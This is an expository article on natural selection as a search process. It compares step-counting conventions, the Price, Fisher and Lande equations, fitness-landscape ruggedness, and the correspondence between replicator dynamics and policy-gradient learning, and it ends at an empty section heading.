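# Natural selection as a search process, and how many steps it has had

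## What it means to call evolution a search, and what counts as a step

Evolution by natural selection is a change in the inherited make-up of a population that happens because some members leave more surviving offspring than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. Biologists and computer scientists often describe this process as a search. New variants arise in every generation, and most are useless or harmful. The few that help tend to become common, and later variants build on them. This process has produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer.

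If evolution is a search, the size of that search depends on what counts as a step. Two people who agree on every biological fact may still give estimates of it that are a millionfold apart, because one counts generations and the other counts organisms.

### How a population changes

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Arthur (2026) quotes in full in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Members of a population must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Wherever all three hold, the population will change.

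A flask has room for 1,000 bacteria. Each has a genotype, the sequence of its DNA, which it copies when it divides. A copying error that a daughter cell inherits is a mutation. If 100 of the bacteria carry a mutation that helps them take up sugar, they might leave on average 1.1 surviving offspring for each one that the others leave. A genotype's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring, which biologists usually state relative to the rest of the population. The advantage, here 0.1, is the selection coefficient, written s.

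The next generation begins as 110 mutants and 900 others. The flask holds only 1,000 cells, so about 109 of the survivors are mutants, and their share has risen from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Arthur gives the general rule that a variant with share p gains sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp) in one generation. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the mutants make up half of the population after 23 generations, nine-tenths after 46 and 99 per cent after about 71. No single bacterium has improved in that time. Once the last cell of the old type has gone, the population has undergone one accepted change, or substitution. A mutation with no effect on fitness also counts as an accepted change if it spreads to the whole population by luck.

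### Hill climbing, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms

People who call evolution a search usually have one of a few computer methods in mind.

Hill climbing, the simplest method, starts with one candidate solution, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the score rises. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) analyzes a basic version that works on a string of n ones and zeros. The program flips each digit with probability 1/n and always continues from the best string so far. When the score is the number of correct digits, the program needs on average at most en(1 + ln(n/2)) tries to get them all right, where e is about 2.718. For 100 digits, this limit is about 1,335 tries, while there are about 10³⁰ possible strings.

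In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, by trying actions and reinforcing those that bring more of a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto, in the 2018 draft of their standard textbook, stress that nobody tells the learner which action was right, and that the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

A genetic algorithm borrows directly from biology. The program keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best, usually also mixing parts of two parents (recombination). Sutton and Barto leave such methods out of their book. They object that evolutionary methods judge a policy only by its final score and don't use information about what happened along the way.

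### Random search and blind search

Evolution is a blind search. Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, but selection keeps the successful ones, and later mutations build on them. In a random search, each candidate is drawn independently of those before it. Because mutations are undirected, many people confuse the two and conclude that evolution is a lottery and so could not have produced an eye.

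The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27²⁸ possible phrases of that length, about 10⁴⁰, and a program that draws whole phrases at random needs about that many draws on average to produce the line.

Adding more searchers hardly helps a random search. Arthur calculates that a billion random draws from a 26-letter alphabet are enough to find a particular word of about six letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion draws each can find one of about twelve. Random search does find improvements, but they soon become rare. In the model of *Can evolution paths be explained by chance alone?* (2018), each new mutant's fitness is drawn independently from the same distribution, and after n births the best fitness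 has risen only about ln n times. This is about 14 improvements in the first million births and 21 in the first billion.

Dawkins's program started from gibberish, copied it many times with occasional errors, picked the copy closest to the target phrase, and bred the next generation from that one. It reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations in three runs. The copying errors were as random as before, and the only change was that each round started from the previous round's best copy.

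Arthur analyses a version without a population, a combination lock whose wheels each stop once they show the right character. With 28 wheels of 27 characters each, his formula gives about 105 spins if the wheels can come right in any order, and 729 if they must come right in a fixed order. Both numbers are far below the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible combinations.

People argued for a long time over whether Dawkins, too, had locked correct letters in place in his program. William Dembski and Robert Marks, two proponents of intelligent design, thought he had, but they concede in *Weasel Ware* that this was a mistake. Locking makes little difference because enough copies have no errors. If each letter has a 1 in 27 chance of being redrawn, about a third of all copies are perfect, so in a large brood the best copy is almost never worse than its parent. *Weasles on Parade* (2009), a post on The Panda's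 Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, reports a test in which locked runs were only about 20 per cent ahead. With four runs of each kind, that gap was within the noise.

### What the phrase leaves out

Dawkins's program compares every copy with a finished sentence, but nothing in nature corresponds to that sentence, as Dawkins said in the book. A bacterium that takes up sugar faster leaves more offspring now, whatever its descendants become. The example therefore shows how much faster it is to accumulate small gains than to wait for one very lucky change, but it isn't evidence that evolution has a target.

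The more serious omission is that the program doesn't require the intermediate stages to be viable. Every correct letter raises the score, no matter what the other letters are. Arthur illustrates the requirement with a word ladder, in which a valid word corresponds to an organism that can live and reproduce. Turning HEAD into TAIL takes four changes if the intermediates can be any string of letters. If they must all be English words, Arthur's route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, which takes five changes. For other pairs of words there may be no route at all.

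Ewert, Dembski and colleagues make this objection from an intelligent design perspective in *Time and Information in Evolution* (2012). When they change a letter-guessing model to give credit only for complete words, the search slows drastically. The same kind of change can be made to the *Hamlet* line. The lock needs about 105 rounds with credit for single letters, about 2,400 with credit only for correct pairs, and about 1.4 million with credit only for correct blocks of four. With credit only for the whole phrase, the figure is back at 10⁴⁰.

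The mathematics is sound, but Ewert and colleagues say their stricter rule is not meant to be realistic, so it is not evidence that real genes behave this way. It does show that the speed of blind search depends on how often a small change helps by itself, which we can learn only from measurements on living things.

### Four ways to count the steps

In *The “Weasel” Saga*, on The Austringer, Wesley Elsberry prints one full run of a short program modelled on Dawkins's. Each generation had 250 strings. The starting phrase did not match the target at any position, and the program finished in generation 41.

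| Unit | One step in this run | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | one round of copying and choosing | 41 |
| Trial | one string, scored once | 10,250 |
| Accepted change | one altered letter in the string that became the next parent | 46 |
| Arithmetic operation | one comparison of a letter with the target | 287,000 |

All four figures are correct answers to the question of how many steps the search took, and the largest is 7,000 times the smallest.

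The length of a search can be measured in generations, which must happen in sequence because each needs parents from the one before, or in trials, the total number of tests. Computer scientists normally report trials. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010) defines run time as the number of times a program evaluates the score, which is roughly the number of generations multiplied by the offspring in each. Converting between the two therefore requires the population size. Dawkins never published his, so his 43 generations cannot be converted into trials. *Dembski Weasels Out* (2009), on The Panda's Thumb, reports three runs with 100 offspring per generation. They took 65, 36 and 100 generations, or 6,500, 3,600 and 10,000 trials.

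Some trials also give more information than others. Arthur's lock finds the phrase in about 105 trials, while Elsberry's program took 10,250. The lock gives feedback on each letter separately, whereas Elsberry's program selects on one total score for the whole string. That is closer to nature, where an organism lives or dies with all its genes together.

Of the 46 accepted changes, 28 put a correct letter in place. The other 18 replaced one wrong letter with another. In generation 31, for example, the first letter changed from W to J, when the correct letter was M. The count of 28 measures how much the search achieved, and it is also the number of differences between the first and last strings. The other 18 changes are still part of the history, and a count of substitutions in real DNA includes changes of this kind. Progress also slowed, with the first 20 correct letters taking 18 generations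 and the last eight taking 23.

The program badly misrepresents how an accepted change spreads. It fills each new generation with copies of a single winner, so everyone gets the change at once, whereas a real mutation has to spread by reproduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, works through the standard formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). A mutation with advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 768 generations. About 77 million organisms therefore live while one accepted change spreads, although other mutations may be spreading at the same time.

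Arithmetic operations are the least well-defined unit. The 287,000 comparisons leave out the random number that Elsberry's program draws for every letter of every string, and counting those draws doubles the figure. Nature has no program whose operations we could list, so an operation count for evolution is the number of operations in an imagined simulation, which depends on how much of each organism's life the simulation includes.

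### Who needs the answer

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, use a guessing model to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. In the model, 20,000 genes each need replacing by a better version, and a given gene has a 1 in 40 chance of finding one in any round. If all the genes had to succeed in the same round, the wait would be 40 to the power 20,000 rounds, a number with about 32,000 digits (the paper gives 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰, which is an arithmetical error). If each gene keeps its improvement while the others go on varying, about 390 rounds are enough.

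Whether 390 rounds fit into "plenty of time" depends on what a round is, and Ewert and colleagues are right to ask. Wilf and Ewens get their 1 in 40 from the mutations in a million births, which they treat as a year's supply, so 390 rounds contain 390 million trials. They allow no time for the better genes to spread, so 390 should not be read as a number of years or generations. By Yudkowsky's formula, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 2,760 generations to take over a population of a million. If every round had to wait for that, the 390 rounds would last about a million generations. If the improvements spread at the same time, the total would be far smaller. The exponential objection fails in both cases, since even a million generations is far fewer than 40 to the power 20,000.

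Natural selection interests AI researchers because it is the only search known to have produced human intelligence, and its size is a reference point for how much search such a result might take. Yudkowsky argues from the slowness of accepted changes that evolution is a poor standard for human engineers, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Others want to know how much computation it would take to repeat the search on a computer. They need to count trials and the operations in each, rather than generations, because running trials in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total number of operations.

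## Describing natural selection as hill climbing, and checking whether the description holds

Counting the steps of a climb makes sense only if the population is climbing. The flask of bacteria in the previous section appears to be climbing, since the fitter type takes over and the average cell gets better at taking up sugar. Biologists describe such changes with three standard equations, named after George Price, Ronald Fisher and Russell Lande. Price's equation holds for any population. Lande's is the one that looks like hill climbing, but it needs assumptions that real populations often don't meet.

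### The Price equation

Price's equation of 1970 gives the change in the average of any trait over one generation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, z̄ is the population average, and w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. The first term is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average error of inheritance, Δz, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

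In the flask example, z is 1 for a mutant and 0 for any other cell, so z̄ starts at 0.1. The average cell leaves 1.01 offspring, so w is 1.1/1.01 = 1.089 for mutants and 0.990 for the rest. The covariance is 0.0089, so the mutants' share rises from 10 to 10.89 per cent, as before. If one in a thousand of the mutants' daughters lost the mutation through a copying error, the second term would be about −0.0001.

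Frank then splits the covariance into two factors, the variance of the trait and the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the flask, the variance is 0.09 and the slope is 0.099. Once 99 per cent of the cells are mutants, the slope has hardly changed, but the variance has fallen to 0.0099. Selection then has less variation to act on, so the mutants' share grows about a tenth as fast.

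The equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Frank points out that its derivation assumes nothing about the values or how they change, and Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it tautological. It also holds for a population on its way to extinction. The equation is a way of sorting the causes of a change, and it can't be evidence that populations climb.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

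In 1930, Fisher considered the case where the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection raises mean relative fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness. In a sexual population, only the additive part of the variance counts, which is the part that parents pass on regardless of which other genes the offspring receive. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that every population climbs.

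Fisher's theorem covers only the first term of the Price equation, with the surroundings held constant, so it doesn't guarantee that mean fitness will rise. In the flask, the variance in w is 0.00088, so mean fitness would rise by 0.088 per cent in the first generation if the fitness of each type stayed fixed. But the flask has room for only 1,000 cells, so the average cell still leaves one survivor. Every cell now has slightly better competitors, which exactly cancels the gain. The theorem doesn't limit how much fitness can fall because of copying errors, competitors or the weather.

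The loss can even exceed the gain. Suppose a strain always leaves 10 per cent more offspring than its neighbours but also poisons the medium, cutting everyone's growth by 30 per cent once it has taken over. It will take over, because its advantage over its neighbours never goes away. Mean fitness is then 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 of its starting value, even though selection acted as the theorem describes in every generation.

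### Lande's equation

Lande's equation, from the late 1970s, handles several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The gradient ∇ln W̄ has one number per trait, which is how fast the logarithm of mean fitness would rise if the average of that trait increased slightly. Together these numbers give the steepest uphill direction. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. Grimmer describes the equation as "literally gradient ascent". The equation assumes that the traits follow a normal distribution and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is.

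W̄ is an average over the whole population, so a spread-out population responds to a smoothed version of the landscape, in which small bumps disappear.

The covariances can bend the path a long way from the steepest direction. Take a population of beetles that would do best with legs 10 standard deviations longer and bodies 4 standard deviations lighter than they have now. Let ln W̄ fall by 0.005 times the squared distance from that optimum, which makes the starting gradient 0.10 for legs and −0.04 for weight. Both traits have a variance of 1. The genes that lengthen legs also tend to add weight, with a covariance of 0.8. In the first generation:

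- Legs change by 1 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.04) = +0.068.
- Weight changes by 0.8 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.04) = +0.040.

The beetles get heavier, although selection favours lighter ones. Their path starts 52 degrees away from the steepest direction and gains fitness at less than half the rate it would have without the covariance. If G stays the same, the longer path looks like this:

| Generation | Legs, weight (covariance 0.8) | Legs, weight (no covariance) |
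|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 50 | 2.5, +1.1 | 3.9, −1.6 |
| 100 | 3.8, +1.2 | 6.3, −2.5 |
| 300 | 6.1, −0.2 | 9.5, −3.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.1, −3.1 | 10.0, −4.0 |

Both populations go uphill all the way. But with a covariance of exactly 1, the beetles would stop at +3 for both traits, on a slope well short of the peak, because no beetle would differ from the others in a direction that raises fitness. People often mistake a population that has stopped changing for one that has reached an optimum.

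### Selection and learning algorithms in one form

Lande's equation has the same shape as the rules by which programs train neural networks. Frank puts them all in one form, the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ is a list of parameters, which might be the average traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero.

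For natural selection, f is the slope of fitness on the traits, M is the traits' covariance matrix, and b comes from the second term of the Price equation. Newton's method, a way of finding a maximum, has the same structure, but its M comes from the curvature of the function. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, estimates f from a sample of the data. Adam, a popular refinement, adds momentum and a separate step size for each parameter.

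Frank writes that this law is a notation for dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Its slopes become true gradients only in the limit where the whole population is close to its average. The law is useful for comparing what different methods use for each term, but methods that share its form aren't necessarily equally good. Newton's method computes its metric to reach the peak faster, while the beetles inherited a metric that moved them in the wrong direction.

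Grimmer makes the stronger claim that some of these algorithms can faithfully simulate an evolving population. He assumes that reproduction is asexual, that a genotype is a list of continuous numbers, and that fitness doesn't depend on the frequency of other types. Mutation adds normally distributed noise with variance μ² in every direction, independently of fitness.

He then follows the descendants of one individual. As long as their variance σ² is small compared with the scale on which the landscape curves, each generation their average position moves by σ² times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation adds μ² to σ². The variance acts as the learning rate, the number that sets the step size in a training program. A single founder has no variance, so the average does not move in the first generation. It moves by μ² times the gradient in the second and 2μ² times the gradient in the third.

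Before long the group is too spread out for the approximation. Grimmer therefore picks a narrower subgroup at random and follows that instead. Its average will usually be off the centre of the larger group, and this random offset is the drift in his model. Its variance w² has to satisfy

w² = μ² − (σ²_next − σ²_now)

If μ² = 0.01 and σ² stays constant, the noise variance w² is 0.01. If the group's variance σ² falls from 0.5 to 0.4, w² rises to 0.11. Since w² can't be negative, σ² can't grow by more than 0.01 per generation. Stochastic gradient descent fits the scheme with noise of this size added, as do several approximations of Newton's method, some after small adjustments. Adam fits only after Grimmer changes how its momentum works.

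Grimmer objects that Frank's force-metric-bias law classifies algorithms without showing which of them a population could carry out. This is a fair description of Frank's derivation. Frank adds the noise term at the end to complete the law, and doesn't derive it from drift.

Grimmer also criticises Stephen Whitelam and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that a program which randomly mutates a network's weights can approximate gradient descent with added noise. Their program always accepts a mutation that improves the loss U, and accepts one that raises it by ΔU with probability exp(−βΔU). This rule comes from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. Grimmer accepts the mathematics but objects that populations have no such temperature, and that a shrinking learning rate would require the temperature or the mutation rate to fall on a schedule. But when the learning rate is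 constant, the two approaches give the same equation, so in that case the disagreement is about what the symbols mean.

Grimmer's scheme is also limited because his noise formula doesn't contain the population size. The total population in his model evolves without any randomness, and drift appears only because the modeller follows some descendants and ignores others. In a real flask of 1,000 cells, drift is sampling error that affects the whole population, and we can't use his formula to calculate how often it eliminates a useful mutation.

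### When fitness depends on who else is there

Lande and Grimmer both assume that the fitness of a type doesn't depend on how common it is. In the preprint *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption where it seemed most likely to hold. They took five beneficial mutations from the early generations of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, in which the bacterium *E. coli* grows in a simple glucose medium with daily dilution, and put each mutation and each pair of mutations into the ancestral strain. This gave 15 mutants. They competed every mutant against the ancestor, and every double mutant against each of its single-mutant parents. Each competition began with one strain at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the population, and they measured how its share changed over two growth cycles.

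According to the abstract, fitness depended on frequency in about 80 per cent of the pairs. The counts, 3 of 5 for single mutants and 27 of 30 for competitions with double mutants, come to 86 per cent. In about three-quarters of the pairs, a strain's advantage shrank as it became more common. In simulations, this typically added hundreds of generations to the time a mutation needs to take over.

Part of the reason is that the food runs out sooner when the mutant is in the majority, so the mutant has less time to gain on the ancestor. Suppose the mutant grows at a rate of 1.1 per hour and the ancestor at 1.0, and the food allows a hundredfold increase in the population. When the ancestor is in the majority, the food lasts ln(100)/1.0 = 4.6 hours, and the natural log of the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. When the mutant is in the majority, the food lasts 4.2 hours,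 and the rise is only 0.42. In the model of Ascensao and colleagues, competition for food can weaken an advantage in this way but can't reverse it.

In at least two pairs the advantage changed sign, with each strain gaining when rare, so the two could coexist indefinitely. The team also found sets of three strains in which the third pairwise result differed from what the other two predicted, typically by around 20 per cent in either direction. This is a problem for the hill description as a whole, because no single list of heights can reproduce all the competition results.

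For most of these mutations, the hill-climbing description predicts the direction of change correctly but its speed poorly. The sample is five mutations in one laboratory environment, but that environment was designed to exclude ecological interactions, so there is little reason to expect their effects to be weaker in nature. The replicator equation, covered in the next section, can handle such cases because it lets fitness change with the mix of types.

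### Other ways for the climb to fail

**Changing environments.** A mutant that leaves twice as many offspring as the resident type in wet years and 0.4 times as many in dry years will die out if the two kinds of year are equally common. Its relative fitness averages 1.2, but one wet and one dry year together multiply its numbers relative to the resident by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The hill here is average log fitness, as in Grimmer's model, and it keeps its shape only while the odds of wet and dry years stay the same. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports increasing evidence that measured landscapes vary greatly between environments.

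In a small population, harmful mutations can spread by luck, through genetic drift. By Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent has a chance of about 0.0003 of taking over a population of 1,000, a third of the chance for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000, the chance is about 4 in a trillion. These figures should be read as effective population sizes, which are usually smaller than the headcount. Drift can also help a population by carrying it off a poor peak. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which the first peak reached was often highest, on average, at an intermediate population size.

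**Mutation load.** New mutations keep moving offspring off the peak, and a high enough mutation rate can change which peak selection favours. If type A has a fitness of 1 but loses 30 per cent of its offspring to harmful mutations (1 × 0.7 = 0.70), it will lose to type B, which has a fitness of 0.9 but loses only 10 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Grimmer mentions that researchers have seen this effect, called "survival of the flattest", in populations of self-copying programs.

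Recombination can hinder the climb by separating mutations that help only in combination. Suppose two mutations each lower fitness by 10 per cent alone but raise it by 10 per cent together. A rare double mutant in a sexual population mates almost entirely with individuals that have neither mutation. If the two genes are inherited independently, only half of its genetic contribution keeps the mutations together, and the double mutant's share of the population is multiplied by about 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 each generation. An asexual double mutant would become more common. Where mutations help independently, recombination speeds up the climb by combining improvements from different lines. Srivastava and colleagues describe both effects, with recombination helping a population on its way to a peak and hindering it once it is there.

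### Local peaks and uphill paths

Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes each genotype as a point, with lines joining genotypes that are one mutation apart and height representing fitness. With L genes in two versions each, there are 2 to the power L points. Wright worried that populations would get stuck on local peaks, genotypes fitter than all their neighbours but not the fittest of all. In the last example, the original type and the double mutant are both peaks, and the single mutants are in the valley between them. A large asexual population can sometimes cross such a valley without a single mutant ever becoming common.

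If five mutations all helped regardless of order, there would be 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 uphill routes from having none of them to having all five. Sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another, removes some of these routes.

Srivastava and colleagues recount a 2006 experiment by Daniel Weinreich and colleagues on five mutations in an *E. coli* gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together, the mutations turn a weak enzyme into a highly efficient one. Weinreich's team built all 32 combinations and measured the antibiotic resistance each gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

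People can cite this result for either side. Epistasis closed 85 per cent of the direct routes, but 18 were open, and evolution needs only one. The true number of routes may be larger, because the count leaves out detours in which a mutation appears and later reverts, or in which other mutations take part. On the other hand, the team chose an endpoint they knew to be good, and one such case can't show how often a good enzyme has no uphill route.

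Local peaks look like less of an obstacle in larger datasets. In 2023, Andrei Papkou and colleagues published a landscape for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), a metabolic enzyme. Their study is one of several recent ones that, according to Srivastava and colleagues, each measure hundreds of thousands of variants. The DHFR landscape was highly rugged, with many peaks. Yet each high peak had uphill routes from a very large set of genotypes, and these sets were almost the same for all the high peaks. Higher peaks tended to be reachable from more genotypes.

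Even a landscape with completely random heights has the same property. A genotype of nine DNA letters has 27 neighbours, so it has a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak. About 9,400 of the 262,144 such genotypes will be peaks. If the heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak has a height of 0.97. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for long sequences, an average peak can be reached by uphill routes from about 53 per cent of all genotypes.

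A population may not reach the best peak even when an uphill path leads there, because most genotypes have uphill paths to many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations on a model of body shapes in which 68 per cent of the walks ended on a local peak and 32 per cent were still moving among equally fit genotypes after a million steps.

Counting peaks can also make a landscape seem easier to climb than it is. In the NK model, a standard artificial landscape, the fitness contribution of each of N genes depends on K others. When K is small, there are fewer peaks than on a random landscape, but long uphill routes become vanishingly rare as the number of genes grows. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose weighting the height of each peak by the chance that a population ends up there. For two peaks of heights 1 and 0.6, their measure of difficulty is 0.04 if nine populations in ten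 reach the higher peak, and 0.36 if only one in ten does.

### Climbs that take too long

A population may also fail to reach any peak in the time available. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes this failure as less well known than getting stuck, and notes that it can happen even when there is only one peak.

For example, suppose three genes are each on (1) or off (0), and fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The only peak, 100, is one mutation away from the start, but a population that follows the sequence takes seven steps to reach it. With a fourth gene, the population can go through the eight genotypes with the new gene off, switch it on, and go through them again in reverse order, for a climb of 15 steps. Each further gene roughly doubles the length, so with 60 genes the climb takes about 10¹⁸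 steps. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces this doubling trick to Klee and Minty, and says that many later constructions follow it.

In the small example, a lucky population can take a shortcut by jumping straight from 000 to 100. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that some NK landscapes with K of 2 or more have no such shortcut from certain starting genotypes. Every uphill path from those genotypes is exponentially long. He also showed that if a standard assumption in computer science is right, no evolutionary process of any kind can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2.

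In 2019 he went further and described single-peaked landscapes on which a population can't reach the peak in a reasonable time, even if it always moves to the fittest neighbour. In an example of his that Srivastava and colleagues quote, the landscape has 120 genes and the population accepts a new change every second, yet the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds). On a landscape without sign epistasis, it would take at most 120 accepted changes.

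*Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) concludes that populations on such landscapes would never settle on a peak and could keep adapting without end. No one knows whether any real population is in this position. The proofs concern the worst landscapes a mathematician can construct, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from them. Direct measurement won't answer the question soon, since 120 genes with two versions each have about 10³⁶ combinations. The proofs do show that a population isn't necessarily near a peak just because it has been climbing for a long time.

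### A checklist

Anyone who wants to treat a particular population as a hill climber can check these points:

- **Variation:** the population has heritable variation in the direction of the expected change. If traits are correlated, use the whole of G and not only the variances.
- **Frequency:** the fitter type wins from a low and from a high starting share. If its advantage changes in size but not in sign, trust the predicted direction and measure the speed.
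- **Environment:** conditions hold steady for as long as a mutation takes to spread, or they vary with known odds and the calculation uses average log fitness.
- **Population size:** the selection coefficient is several times larger than 1/N, where N is the effective population size.
- **Mutation:** the comparison between types includes the offspring that each one loses to harmful mutations.
- **Recombination:** reproduction is asexual, or the mutations help more or less independently of each other.
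- **Scope of the claim:** the claim is about the next few accepted changes. A claim that the population will reach the highest peak, or any peak, needs separate evidence about the paths.

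## Describing natural selection as reinforcement learning, and where the two differ

A population of competing bacteria and a program that learns which action to choose can follow the same equation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) is one of several recent papers that set the two side by side. The parts correspond like this:

| Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
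| A genotype | An action |
| Its share of the population | The probability of choosing that action |
| Its fitness | The reward for that action |
| The mix of types in the population | The policy |

In this scheme, the population is the learner. A single bacterium corresponds to one choice of an action, and its whole life to one reward. People often mistakenly treat the organism as the learner. Many organisms do also learn, which complicates the comparison later in this section.

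### The replicator equation

Let nᵢ be the number of organisms of type i, and suppose they multiply at a rate fᵢ, so that dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ. If xᵢ is the type's share of the population, the whole population grows at the average rate f̄ = Σxᵢfᵢ. A share changes at the type's own growth rate minus the growth rate of the whole, which gives the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Types that are fitter than average gain share, and types that are less fit than average lose it. When generations are separate, a type with share xᵢ and fᵢ offspring per individual has a share of xᵢfᵢ/f̄ in the next generation, where f̄ is the average number of offspring across the population. The sugar-eating mutants' rise from 10 to 10.9 per cent follows from this rule with two types.

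The derivation doesn't require fᵢ to be constant, so fitness can depend on which other types are present. But the equation leaves out chance and mutation, so a type whose share is zero stays at zero.

### Policy gradients, ordinary and natural

Many learning programs use a softmax policy. Each action has a score yᵢ, and the program chooses it with probability πᵢ = exp(yᵢ)/Σexp(yⱼ). With rewards rᵢ, the average reward is r̄ = Σπᵢrᵢ. A policy gradient method changes the scores in the direction that raises r̄ fastest. Increasing yᵢ slightly makes action i more likely and all the others less likely, and the net effect on the average reward is

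∂r̄/∂yᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This equation gives the change in the score yᵢ, not in the probability πᵢ, although its right-hand side looks like the replicator equation. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, so πᵢ changes at a rate of πᵢ times the difference between the change in yᵢ and the average change in all the scores. The change in yᵢ already contains a factor of πᵢ, so that factor enters twice. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that the extra factor makes an ordinary policy gradient very slow to raise the probability of a rare action, however good the action is.

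The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, and not by how much the scores change. In practice this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix (the Fisher information) with entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on the diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere. Each score then changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄. The average of these changes is zero, so

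dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness.

For example, if three types with fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 start at 90, 9 and 1 per cent of a population, the average fitness is initially 1.011.

| Type | Fitness | Share | Change per unit time, natural gradient (replicator) | Change per unit time, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.0099 | −0.00156 |
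| B | 1.1 | 0.09 | +0.0080 | +0.00146 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.01 | +0.0019 | +0.00010 |

Under the replicator equation, C's share grows by 18.9 per cent per unit time and B's by 8.9 per cent. Under the ordinary gradient, C's share grows by 1.0 per cent and B's by 1.6 per cent, so the best type, C, grows more slowly than the second best, B.

The gap between the two widens over the full run. With the replicator equation, B never gets above 32 per cent, and C makes up half of the population at time 27. With the ordinary gradient and the same step size, B takes over first and reaches 96 per cent at around time 480. Meanwhile, C's share falls from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent, even though C is the fittest type, and doesn't reach one half until about time 870. A larger step size would shorten all these times, but B would still take over first.

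Types of equal fitness also behave differently under the ordinary policy gradient and the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that if two options are equally good and no other is better, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other under the ordinary gradient. Under the replicator equation, their ratio never changes. The claim that evolution "does policy gradient" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

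Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect in a simple game. The player wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. A third action always loses. They compared the regret of the softmax policy gradient with that of Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation with separate generations. Regret is the shortfall compared with the best single action in hindsight. Hedge's regret stayed constant however long the game was, while the policy gradient's grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient's probability of playing tails was so low that the algorithm could hardly raise it.

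In that game both programs observed what every action would have earned, but most learning programs observe only the reward for the action they took. To follow the replicator equation on average, such a program has to divide each reward by the probability of the action. An action with a probability of 1 per cent is then updated about once in a hundred rounds, with its reward multiplied by a hundred. In the ordinary gradient, the extra factor πᵢ cancels this division. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that replicator-style updates are noisier for this reason. A population doesn't need the correction, because all its types reproduce at the same time, and its noise comes from genetic drift.

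### Other routes to the same equation

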